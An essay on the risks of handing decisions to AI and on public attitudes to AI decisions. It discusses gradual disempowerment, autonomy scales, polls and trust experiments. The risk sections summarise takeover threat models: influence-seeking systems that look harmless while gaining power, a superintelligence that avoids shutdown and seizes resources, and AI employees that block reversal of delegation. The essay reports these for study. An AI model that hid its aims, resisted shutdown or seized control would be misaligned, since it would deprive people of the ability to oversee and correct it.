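# Whether societies can refuse to let AI make decisions, and what refusal costs

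## Delegating decisions to AI, and the risk arguments that assume people will

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or institution used to make. Software already chooses which products shoppers see, places trades on financial markets and plans deliveries. More capable systems could take over decisions about hiring, lending, policing or war. People mostly delegate because they expect the machine to be faster, cheaper or more accurate than the official or manager who used to decide.

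Some researchers think that this process could end in catastrophe even if no machine ever rebels. In their account, people hand over decisions one useful step at a time until they no longer control their own economies and governments and cannot regain control. This argument assumes that people will keep handing decisions over. A society might instead refuse, by making a deliberate collective choice, backed by a rule or a firm norm, that AI will not make certain decisions. People disagree about whether a society could keep to such a choice, how much output and technological progress it would lose, and how much danger it would avoid.

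### Four degrees of delegation

People can delegate a decision to AI to different degrees. Suppose, for example, that a woman who has lost her job claims housing benefit. An official must establish her rent, savings and household size before granting or refusing the claim.

If the AI only advises, the official works much as he did before. The system summarises the file and flags a difference between the rent on the form and the rent on the lease. He reads both documents, works out what the discrepancy means and writes the decision himself. If the software fails, the claim takes a little longer.

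At the next degree of delegation, the AI proposes a decision and a person approves it. The system drafts the whole decision, such as a refusal because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and the letter goes out only after an official signs it. The official now checks the draft for errors instead of working out the answer himself. He can reject any draft, but if in practice he signs every one, the AI has in effect made the decisions.

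With more delegation, the AI decides and a person may overrule it. If it refuses a claim, the claimant hears within minutes, before any official has seen the decision. She may appeal, or a supervisor may happen to check her case as part of a sample. The biggest change is that she goes without the money if officials do nothing, whereas her claim would stay open if an official ignored a draft.

At the top of the scale, the AI decides alone. People wrote the benefit rules and bought the software, but no official has the authority to change the decision on this claim, and any appeal goes to another automated system.

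Engineers have graded automation along such lines for decades. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI systems that companies build for their own use, the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it by treating gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree. The benefit office, for example, could collect bank records automatically and still leave the choice to an official.

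The closest published match to the four degrees is a scale for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent involves an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or comes to an action that the user said in advance would need consent. In a benefit office run this way, officials would see the difficult claims and the agent would settle the rest without them. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene. If an agent ran a country's housing payments, an observer could stop all of them but could not correct one mistaken refusal. A government could truthfully describe either arrangement as human oversight, which is a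 reason to ask what power the human holds.

### Three kinds of refusal

A person can decline to use AI without binding anyone else. The official may switch off the assistant, or the claimant may insist on talking to a human. An institution can forbid AI in its own work. The benefit agency, for example, may order that only officials decide claims, while a bank lets software decide loans. A society can forbid AI to everyone through a law that covers the agency, its contractors and private insurers. A human-only decision is one that a rule reserves for a person, even if an AI system could make it.

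These choices differ in who can undercut them. An official who works without AI will look slow beside colleagues who use it. A firm that forbids AI has to compete with firms that allow it. When a whole country forbids it, all domestic firms are under the same restriction, and only foreign competitors can gain an advantage by using it. One person's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a society can do. Individual refusals amount to a collective one only if enough people refuse firmly enough for a norm to form.

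A society can also refuse some degrees of delegation and allow others. A legislature might welcome advice from AI, require a person to sign off on each benefit decision, and outlaw only those systems that nobody can overrule. Most of the interesting disputes are about which degrees to refuse, since a ban on advice would mean giving up far more than a ban on decisions made by AI alone, and would be much harder to enforce.

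Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes an extreme case of refusal. A traveller finds a country that destroyed its newer machines centuries before, after a professor persuaded the inhabitants that machines would eventually supplant them. Butler had already alluded in 1863 to the possibility of machines dominating humanity, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh counts him among the forerunners of the present debate in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

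### How willing delegation could end badly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed argument that ordinary delegation could ruin humanity. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no sudden takeover. They class the end of that process as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and they think it could include extinction. They use the word alignment broadly, for the degree to which any system, whether a piece of software or a national economy, satisfies what people want. Their case consists of six claims:

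1. Governments, economies and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways: openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
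4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so that a fault in one can worsen the rest. Wealth can buy policy, for example, and policy can create more wealth.
6. If several systems drift at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

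The argument rests mainly on the claim about implicit influence. Workers receive about 60 per cent of the gross domestic product of the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. A state likewise needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and this need gives them influence. In the benefit office, for example, an official who finds a new rule cruel can read it generously, complain to his superiors or resign, and a government that wants the rule enforced has to take thousands of such officials into account. If software does their work, it applies the rule as written, everywhere, on the day it changes.

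Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These states live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens' taxes, and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because an oil state still needs human police and clerks. No one has observed a state that needs hardly anybody, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that we have never seen a state without this implicit alignment with its citizens' interests.

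Their explanation of why people would go so far begins with competition between firms. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that has a manager review each of these decisions must pay for the manager's time and wait for an answer, while its rival has already acted. Customers and capital move to the rival, and the slower firm may in the end be unable to compete. A company can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few comparable costs apply to AI. Workers and employers who expect AI to take over a task also stop investing in the skill, which leaves fewer competent people and speeds up the shift to AI.

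This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how large the handicap is. The careful firm loses only if the AI's decisions are still better after counting its mistakes and the human check costs more than the mistakes it catches. Both conditions may hold for ordering stock but not for approving a drug. On the same account, states feel similar pressure from one another in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. They also have a motive that firms lack, because AI systems under a government's control don't take bribes, build their own power base or challenge orders out of conviction.

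Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, mainly because stopping it could be difficult. If voters see human work disappearing and ask the state to protect it, the companies that gain from replacing people can spend part of the gain on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they have more to spend the next time. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A state that taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income eases the economic loss, but leaves its citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

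Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder course of events that might be hard to notice, because output grows, people get richer and only their share of influence shrinks, so the familiar statistics look healthy throughout. All of this shows that stopping would be difficult, but not that an attempt would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible. They list measures such as laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and cultural norms against giving AI too much autonomy. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the more tempted they will be to get round it.

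Six years earlier, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a similar decline, with more attention to the goals the machines would pursue. Machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that can be measured quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a person's stated satisfaction than to help that person live well. On this view, a benefit agency that judges itself by the number of claims it closes will acquire software that is very good at closing claims, but not necessarily at deciding them correctly. People correct the measures for a while as they go wrong. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning to correct, and society keeps pursuing the measures even when the results are bad. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He expects that some states may try to slow down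 and will fall behind economically and militarily, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

He adds a second route, which he calls "going out with a bang". Training might produce systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Early on, these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Society might come to rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures in which people permanently lose control.

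Delegating decisions plays a smaller part in Kasirzadeh's account. Her accumulative hypothesis is that lesser disruptions from AI build up and interact, weakening society until some trigger brings irreversible collapse. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Automated trading has already made markets unstable, and they collapse. Deepfakes have left too little trust for a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. AI systems do make decisions in this world, but a good part of the harm comes from people who use AI to attack, deceive or watch other people. The scenario depends more on mass adoption than on delegated authority, so a country where humans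 decided every benefit claim could still suffer most of the harm.

### Arguments in which nobody consents

In older and better-known arguments, AI takes power against people's will, so nobody has to approve of its decisions or authorize them. Kasirzadeh groups these arguments under a decisive hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, causes an abrupt catastrophe. They usually rest on two ideas. A system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, serve very different goals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates humanity because people might turn it off and because their bodies contain material it could use. In Kasirzadeh's reconstruction of how such a catastrophe would unfold, the system first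 gains computing power, then spreads through economic networks and infrastructure, and each gain makes the next one easier and outside intervention less likely.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) contrast the causal chains that lead to catastrophe and to permanent disempowerment. In a catastrophe, AI causes harm, the harm spreads, and attempts to intervene and recover fail. Permanent disempowerment can instead begin with a transfer of authority to AI, after which human agency erodes and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. This can happen without any disaster, and people may remain prosperous throughout.

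Critics go wrong when they confuse Kulveit and colleagues' argument with a claim that AI systems will conspire. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against humanity, and that checks and balances are the more likely outcome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument involves no collusion and doesn't need AI systems to revolt, disobey or even misunderstand their instructions. Cowen's objection would count against a claim of conspiracy, but Mowshowitz is right about the text, since Kulveit and colleagues expressly set coordinated power-seeking aside.

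Some accounts involve both willing delegation and a seizure of power. In Christiano's second route, people gladly adopt useful AI systems but eventually cannot remove them. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman complained that its wording misleads readers into imagining an ending without force. In his view, the AI systems would by then control or create military power that humanity could not overcome. Because systems that people adopt willingly could later coerce them, refusing to delegate could matter even to someone who mainly fears a seizure of power, though it would matter less if the dangerous system never needed anyone's permission to act.

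### The four premises

The arguments from voluntary delegation assume that decisions will pass to AI and stay there. People might hand decisions over willingly, because rivals force them to, or without noticing. The argument needs only one of these to be true, but it also requires that people cannot take the decisions back afterwards. A poll that found the public hostile to AI decisions would therefore not refute the argument, because a hostile manager may still give way to a competitor. Good evidence that societies can reverse a delegation they regret would weaken it far more.

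Writers often fail to distinguish people's willingness to delegate decisions to AI from the pressure on them to do so. Mowshowitz says that people will "voluntarily grant" AI more and more power, and later that competition will compel every corporation, person and government to put AI in charge or lose to those who do. Both descriptions may fit the same manager, but they call for different responses. Opponents of delegation have to persuade or outvote people who prefer machine decisions, but where people delegate reluctantly to keep up with rivals, any restriction has to bind the rivals too.

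According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, workers will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output no longer quite reflects the values of the people in them, important work may drift away from human values even though each member chose to use the assistant. The strongest form of the premise that competition pressures people to delegate is that automation is inevitable, whatever anyone wants.

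People may not notice small losses of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* already makes the search for tipping points a research priority, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses might go undetected until people have ceded their authority. People may also believe they still hold power because their institutions look the same. In the future that *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes, citizens keep their votes and officials keep their titles while automated processes determine what happens. Sociologists find this inattention the hardest premise to accept. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

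A bad policy of delegating decisions to AI becomes a catastrophe if it cannot be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano gave two reasons to expect those safeguards to fail. Once society has handed its work to something like a hundred billion artificial employees, it has no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The first reason could apply long before the second. For example, a benefit agency that replaced its officials with software ten years ago would face no resistance from the software, but it could return to human decisions only if someone still knew how to assess a claim and the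 agency could keep paying claimants while it trained new officials.

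## How to find out whether people would accept AI decisions

The arguments from voluntary delegation depend on people handing decisions over to AI, which would happen most easily if they wanted to. Researchers can test whether people want to by asking which decisions they would leave to AI, or by watching what they do when an AI system offers them an answer. So far, most Americans have told pollsters that they don't want AI to make important decisions alone, but in experiments most people who consulted an AI system adopted its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

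### What people tell pollsters

Researchers at Rutgers University asked the question most directly. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, they surveyed 5,154 American adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on any of these without human supervision. Between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involved, depending on the decision. Another 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final call, and 26 per cent said the same about parole.

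The researchers drew their sample from an online panel of volunteers and weighted it to match the population. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct. But people who answer surveys online are presumably more comfortable with technology than average, so the choice of sample probably doesn't explain the hostility.

For the benefit office, these answers would mean that about half the public rejects even a system that summarises the file for an official, and almost nobody accepts one that settles claims alone. The published figures give less information about the arrangement in between, where AI decides and a person may overrule it. Some respondents may count an appeal to an official as human supervision and others may not. This gap matters because an agency that wanted to automate would probably propose this arrangement.

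Respondents to such polls may be imagining an inaccurate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addressed this by asking whom people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of the 1,397 randomly chosen American adults interviewed by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026, only 3 per cent said they would rely solely on the AI, 14 per cent solely on the human, and 81 per cent on both.

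The answers show that very few people want to drop the doctor, even when told that the AI is more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, overstated the result when he took the 81 per cent as a sign of distrust in AI. Respondents were told that the AI is more accurate than the human, not that it is more accurate than the two together, and a patient could sensibly expect a doctor to catch some of the machine's mistakes. Only the 14 per cent who chose the human alone clearly preferred a less accurate reading.

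In the same poll, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15 per cent said they would be willing. Opinion was much more evenly divided on using AI to select military targets, which 51 per cent opposed and 36 per cent supported. One possible explanation for this surprising difference is that people object most to AI decisions that affect them directly, but the questions differ in many ways, and people may assume that an officer approves each target.

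The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports on a survey by Johns Hopkins University researchers in which more than 73 per cent of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and extended to the people who view AI most positively. Wanting this right is a much weaker demand than refusing to let AI make decisions. A benefits agency could let software decide every claim and still have a person answer the telephone, and whether that person could change a decision would depend on how legislators wrote the right.

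People might oppose AI judges only because they think AI is bad at judging. Their objection would then fade as AI improved. For YouGov's *Survey* (2026), the polling company asked 1,099 American citizens, between 31 March and 2 April 2026, to compare AI with people who do various jobs professionally, both now and ten years from now:

| Task | AI better now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
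|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 50% | 17% | 42% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

The rest thought AI about equal or weren't sure. People expect AI to get noticeably better at diagnosis but hardly at all at ethics. Some may doubt that the technology will improve at ethics, and would change their minds if it did. Others may think an ethical decision has to come from a person, so no result would persuade them. YouGov's question doesn't separate these views. YouGov also found that 23 per cent of people trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. For providing accurate information, the split was 47 per cent to 45.

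Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) hints that some objections to AI don't depend on how capable people think it is. Since 2023, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people has fallen by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but it has barely changed for hiring recommendations.

All these polls cover the United States, and opinion in other countries may well differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects opinion from more than 30 countries. A blog summary of it, *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026), reports that 58 per cent of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, and that more than 80 per cent did in India and China. Of all the publics surveyed, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly,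 at 31 per cent. A public that trusts its regulators might mind an automated benefit office less, or it might find it easier to get one banned. High use at work doesn't show whether either is true, so it would be a mistake to assume that Indian, Chinese or European voters share the American view of AI decisions.

### What people do with AI answers

The Americans who don't want AI in charge use it a great deal. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, and 27 per cent used AI every day. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 49 per cent said they ever use a chatbot. The gap is probably due in part to wording, since the Rutgers figure includes anyone who has tried a major AI tool even once. Pew also found that 20 per cent of all adults get medical advice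 from chatbots and 10 per cent get emotional support or advice.

People can use AI without letting it decide. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, came closer to measuring delegation by surveying 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but this doesn't show how many outputs they accepted unchecked, because a worker may check a draft carefully and find little to change. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) gives more direct evidence. More than a quarter of the 1,501 adults polled in late May had acted on an AI answer within the past week without checking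 it.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by a statistical model or by a human. People who had watched the model make mistakes tended to bet on the human, even if they had also seen the model do better. This tendency to reject a machine's judgment even when it is more accurate than a person's is called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what they called algorithm appreciation: people estimating such things as a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the aversion in the 2015 experiments set in after people saw the machine fail. But both sets of experiments predate chatbots that answer almost anything in fluent prose.

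Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested what people do with such a chatbot. They ran three preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods recorded in advance) on 1,372 people in all. Participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether its answers were right or wrong.

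People did better with a correct assistant than with no AI, but worse with a faulty one, because they followed it. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93 per cent of the correct answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Kyle Orland's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, were more likely to follow it.

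Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it override his own judgment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, distinguishes it from cognitive offloading, in which the tool supports the person's judgment instead of replacing it. Someone who adds up a claimant's savings with a calculator is offloading, because he still decides which accounts count, but if he asks a chatbot whether the claimant qualifies and writes down the reply, he has let the chatbot decide.

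The distinction may affect whether people can take decisions back from AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge. It contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which made work much more efficient without a similar loss. The decline varied with the students' age and supervision, so it depends on more than access to the tool. But if officials lose skills as these students did, it would be harder to return decisions to people.

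Studies like these are hard to interpret because following a good adviser is sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36 per cent of the time when no AI was available and 6 per cent of the time when they could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

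In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI made people much less accurate but much more confident. People with access answered 10 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. Their average confidence was 75.9 on the researchers' scale, compared with 29.6 for people working alone.

In the last experiment the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and without money at stake the share of people who declined it fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent. Much AI advice already reaches people this way. Pew found that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. People who glance at such a summary don't think of it as handing over a decision, so these experiments are better evidence that people delegate without noticing than that they delegate willingly.

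The experiments show that people are poor at noticing when their usual trust in AI has stopped being justified. They don't show that people are foolish to trust it, since participants couldn't know that someone had picked the questions to defeat the model, and in daily life the same trust may usually be justified. A forgotten detail in a film also matters less to people than a job or a diagnosis.

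The problem looks milder in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that users might form distorted beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to rate conversations more favourably when the potential for harm was greater. The analysis covers only what people typed, so it can't show how many later followed the chatbot's suggestions. Even a low rate per conversation can affect many people if they talk to chatbots every day.

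Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 technology experts to comment, and 386 replied. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 56 per cent expected a much more advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Many wrote that people would accept this passively. Those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to reply, so the forecast is weak evidence of what the public will do.

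### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

Some of the apparent conflict between polls about AI and figures on its use arises because they concern different activities. Someone can consistently ask a chatbot for a recipe and oppose AI parole boards. Even when a poll and a usage figure concern the same activity, they may describe different people. In an earlier YouGov poll, *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 54 per cent said that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if they stopped short of a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan. Pew found that 20 per cent of American adults get medical advice from chatbots, but they could all be people who had no objection. To show that people use AI in ways they think should not be allowed, a study would have to ask the same individuals both questions.

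A deeper reason is that the polls ask about decisions that other people impose. Someone who consults a chatbot chooses the question and can ignore the answer, but someone whose benefit claim goes to an automated office can do neither. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, thinks that people draw the line at unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives. If she is right, the objection could persist even if everyone used AI daily. This is consistent with her survey, in which 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50 per cent in the whole population.

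In most institutions, the people who choose how to decide are not the people who live with the decision. The same person can feel differently about AI in each role. A manager might hate the thought of software rejecting her own job application but happily let it sort two hundred applications from strangers, because it saves her an afternoon. Polls of the general public mainly reach people in their role as applicants, patients and claimants, whereas the spread of AI depends on managers and officials. This is the biggest weakness of the polls as a test of voluntary delegation. A survey of hiring managers, loan officers and heads of benefit offices about their own work would be a much better test.

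Usage figures have their own weakness as a measure of willingness, because some people use AI under pressure from their employers. Of the employed adults in the Rutgers survey, 44 per cent used AI for work and 31 per cent said their job required it. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gallup, and that the share who said their organisation had adopted AI tools rose from 41 to 47 per cent in a single quarter.

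Stakes also affect how readily people turn to AI, but it's hard to say how much. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, requests for AI advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of a possible six, and correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. People who had no AI and the same money at risk got 27 per cent right. Shaw and Nave likewise found that incentives didn't stop people from following a faulty assistant. The prospect of a prison sentence might make people far more careful than ten cents did, but it might not if the person deciding is a judge or an official who wouldn't serve the sentence.

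Pollsters also let people reject AI decisions without facing any consequences. A real offer would involve a trade-off. Suppose the benefit office told the woman who has lost her job that software could decide her claim today, or an official could decide it in six weeks. She might oppose AI decisions on principle and still choose the software because her rent is due. Someone who didn't mind the idea of automated benefits might become furious when software rejects his claim. None of the polls described above offers a choice with real consequences, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would change their minds in either direction.

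### How to separate lasting objection from unfamiliarity

Supporters of automation can reply that people always distrust what they haven't tried, and that the objections will fade once AI has decided a few of their claims quickly and correctly. If so, the case for refusal is weak. Heavy users of AI do view it more favourably than non-users, but this doesn't show that use changes minds, because people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Among people who hadn't used it in the past month, 9 per cent expected a positive effect and 54 per cent a negative one.

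Over time, though, Americans have become more negative about AI as more of them have come to feel knowledgeable about it. According to Gallup, the share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent, and from 36 to 47 per cent among adults under 30. This counts against the simplest version of the unfamiliarity argument, in which more acquaintance brings more acceptance. It doesn't refute a subtler version, because people can feel knowledgeable about AI without having had it decide something for them. They may not even know more about it. When Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI true or false, daily users averaged 49 per cent correct against 48 per cent for all respondents, though 82 per cent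 of daily users said they understood the basics.

In Pew's February survey, 60 per cent of people who don't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 per cent cited concern about their personal information and 45 per cent cited distrust of the answers. Only 29 per cent said not knowing how to use them was a major reason. Two-thirds said they were not too likely or not at all likely to start using them within a year.

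To find out whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to ask the same people more than once. Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres near their homes rose by 12.5 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. People's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. That is reasonably stable for an opinion about something new, but four months is a short time, and Annenberg had no control over what happened to people in between. It also didn't ask them whether AI should make decisions about them.

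A better study would add real decisions and randomly assign people to different ways of making them. A city could begin with decisions that are minor and easy to reverse, such as whether to grant residents parking permits. For one group of applicants, officials would decide alone. For a second group, AI would decide and an official would hear any appeal. For a third, AI would decide and another automated system would hear any appeal, though the city would have to correct proven mistakes after the study ended. Because assignment would be random, enthusiasm for AI could not explain any later difference between the groups.

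The researchers would audit the decisions to keep error rates similar, and would tell half the people in each group what those rates were. They would also need to keep the AI's mistakes in the trial. The 2015 experiments found that people were averse to a model after watching it fail, so a trial that showed only successes would overstate how well acceptance lasts.

The researchers would ask everyone the same questions about permits, benefits and parole before the trial, after six months, and a year after that. They would also let people choose who should decide their next permit, and follow their choice. The table lists the conclusions that different results would support.

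| Result at the final interview | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People who dealt with AI object less than those who dealt with officials | Much of the objection was unfamiliarity |
| People object less only if they learned the error rates | They doubted that AI was accurate |
| People object less only if they could appeal to an official | They mind having no human to turn to |
| People accept AI for permits but not for parole | Experience with minor decisions doesn't carry over to grave ones |
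| Nobody's view changes, even where the AI did well | The objection is likely to last |

Such a study seems feasible, since 93 per cent of Annenberg's first group came back for the second round. With about 1,240 people, it could measure an average change in opinion to within about three and a half points. Comparing two groups of that size would widen the margin of error to about five points, so a trial with some 3,700 people in three groups could detect a ten-point fall in opposition but probably not a three-point one.

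The binding choice would be the most informative part. If people who say they object to AI decisions pick the official even when the official takes longer, their objection is firm enough to affect what institutions do. If most of them pick the AI because it answers the same day, they may still sincerely want a law against AI decisions, just as a driver who speeds can want speed limits. But their objection alone wouldn't stop institutions from delegating decisions to AI, and a refusal would need a rule that also bound the people who asked for it.

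## How public objection becomes a binding rule

Public objection to AI decisions doesn't restrain anyone until people organise and turn it into a rule. Legislators and judges in Europe and the United States have made such rules for loans, dismissals, medical care and policing. Most of the rules require a person to take part in a decision, and only a few forbid AI altogether. Since 2025 governments have weakened or postponed several of them, often arguing that the rules would burden business or let other countries get ahead.

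### Whether the public will stay passive

Forecasters who predict disaster may underrate how hard people will work to avert it. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to head off a revolution. Before the year 2000, some people expected computers to fail in large numbers, but programmers corrected most of the faulty dates in time. This supposed error has been called sleepwalk bias since 2016, and supporters of the idea give two explanations for it. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters mix predictions with warnings. Someone who says that a disaster is coming may mean that it will come unless people act, and then people do act.

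Critics answer with disasters that people saw coming, such as the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. They add that humanity survived the Cold War partly by luck, so its survival is weak evidence of foresight. Without a representative sample of old warnings, we can't tell from either side's examples how common the error is. It probably also varies with the danger, since people can act only if they notice a harm in time and have a way to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to notice if, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, people grew richer while they lost influence.

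Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more detailed case against the picture of a passive public. He objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback that speeds up the decline but omit feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe that AI threatens their livelihoods may refuse to use it or demand limits on it, whatever its real effects. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their response could therefore help prevent it.

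Beliefs affect policy only when people organise around them, and Jedlička expects two opposing camps. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would have good reason to defend the technology, as would people who had lost work or independence to it to fight it. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced. The Writers Guild of America, for example, won limits on Hollywood studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Jedlička admits that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

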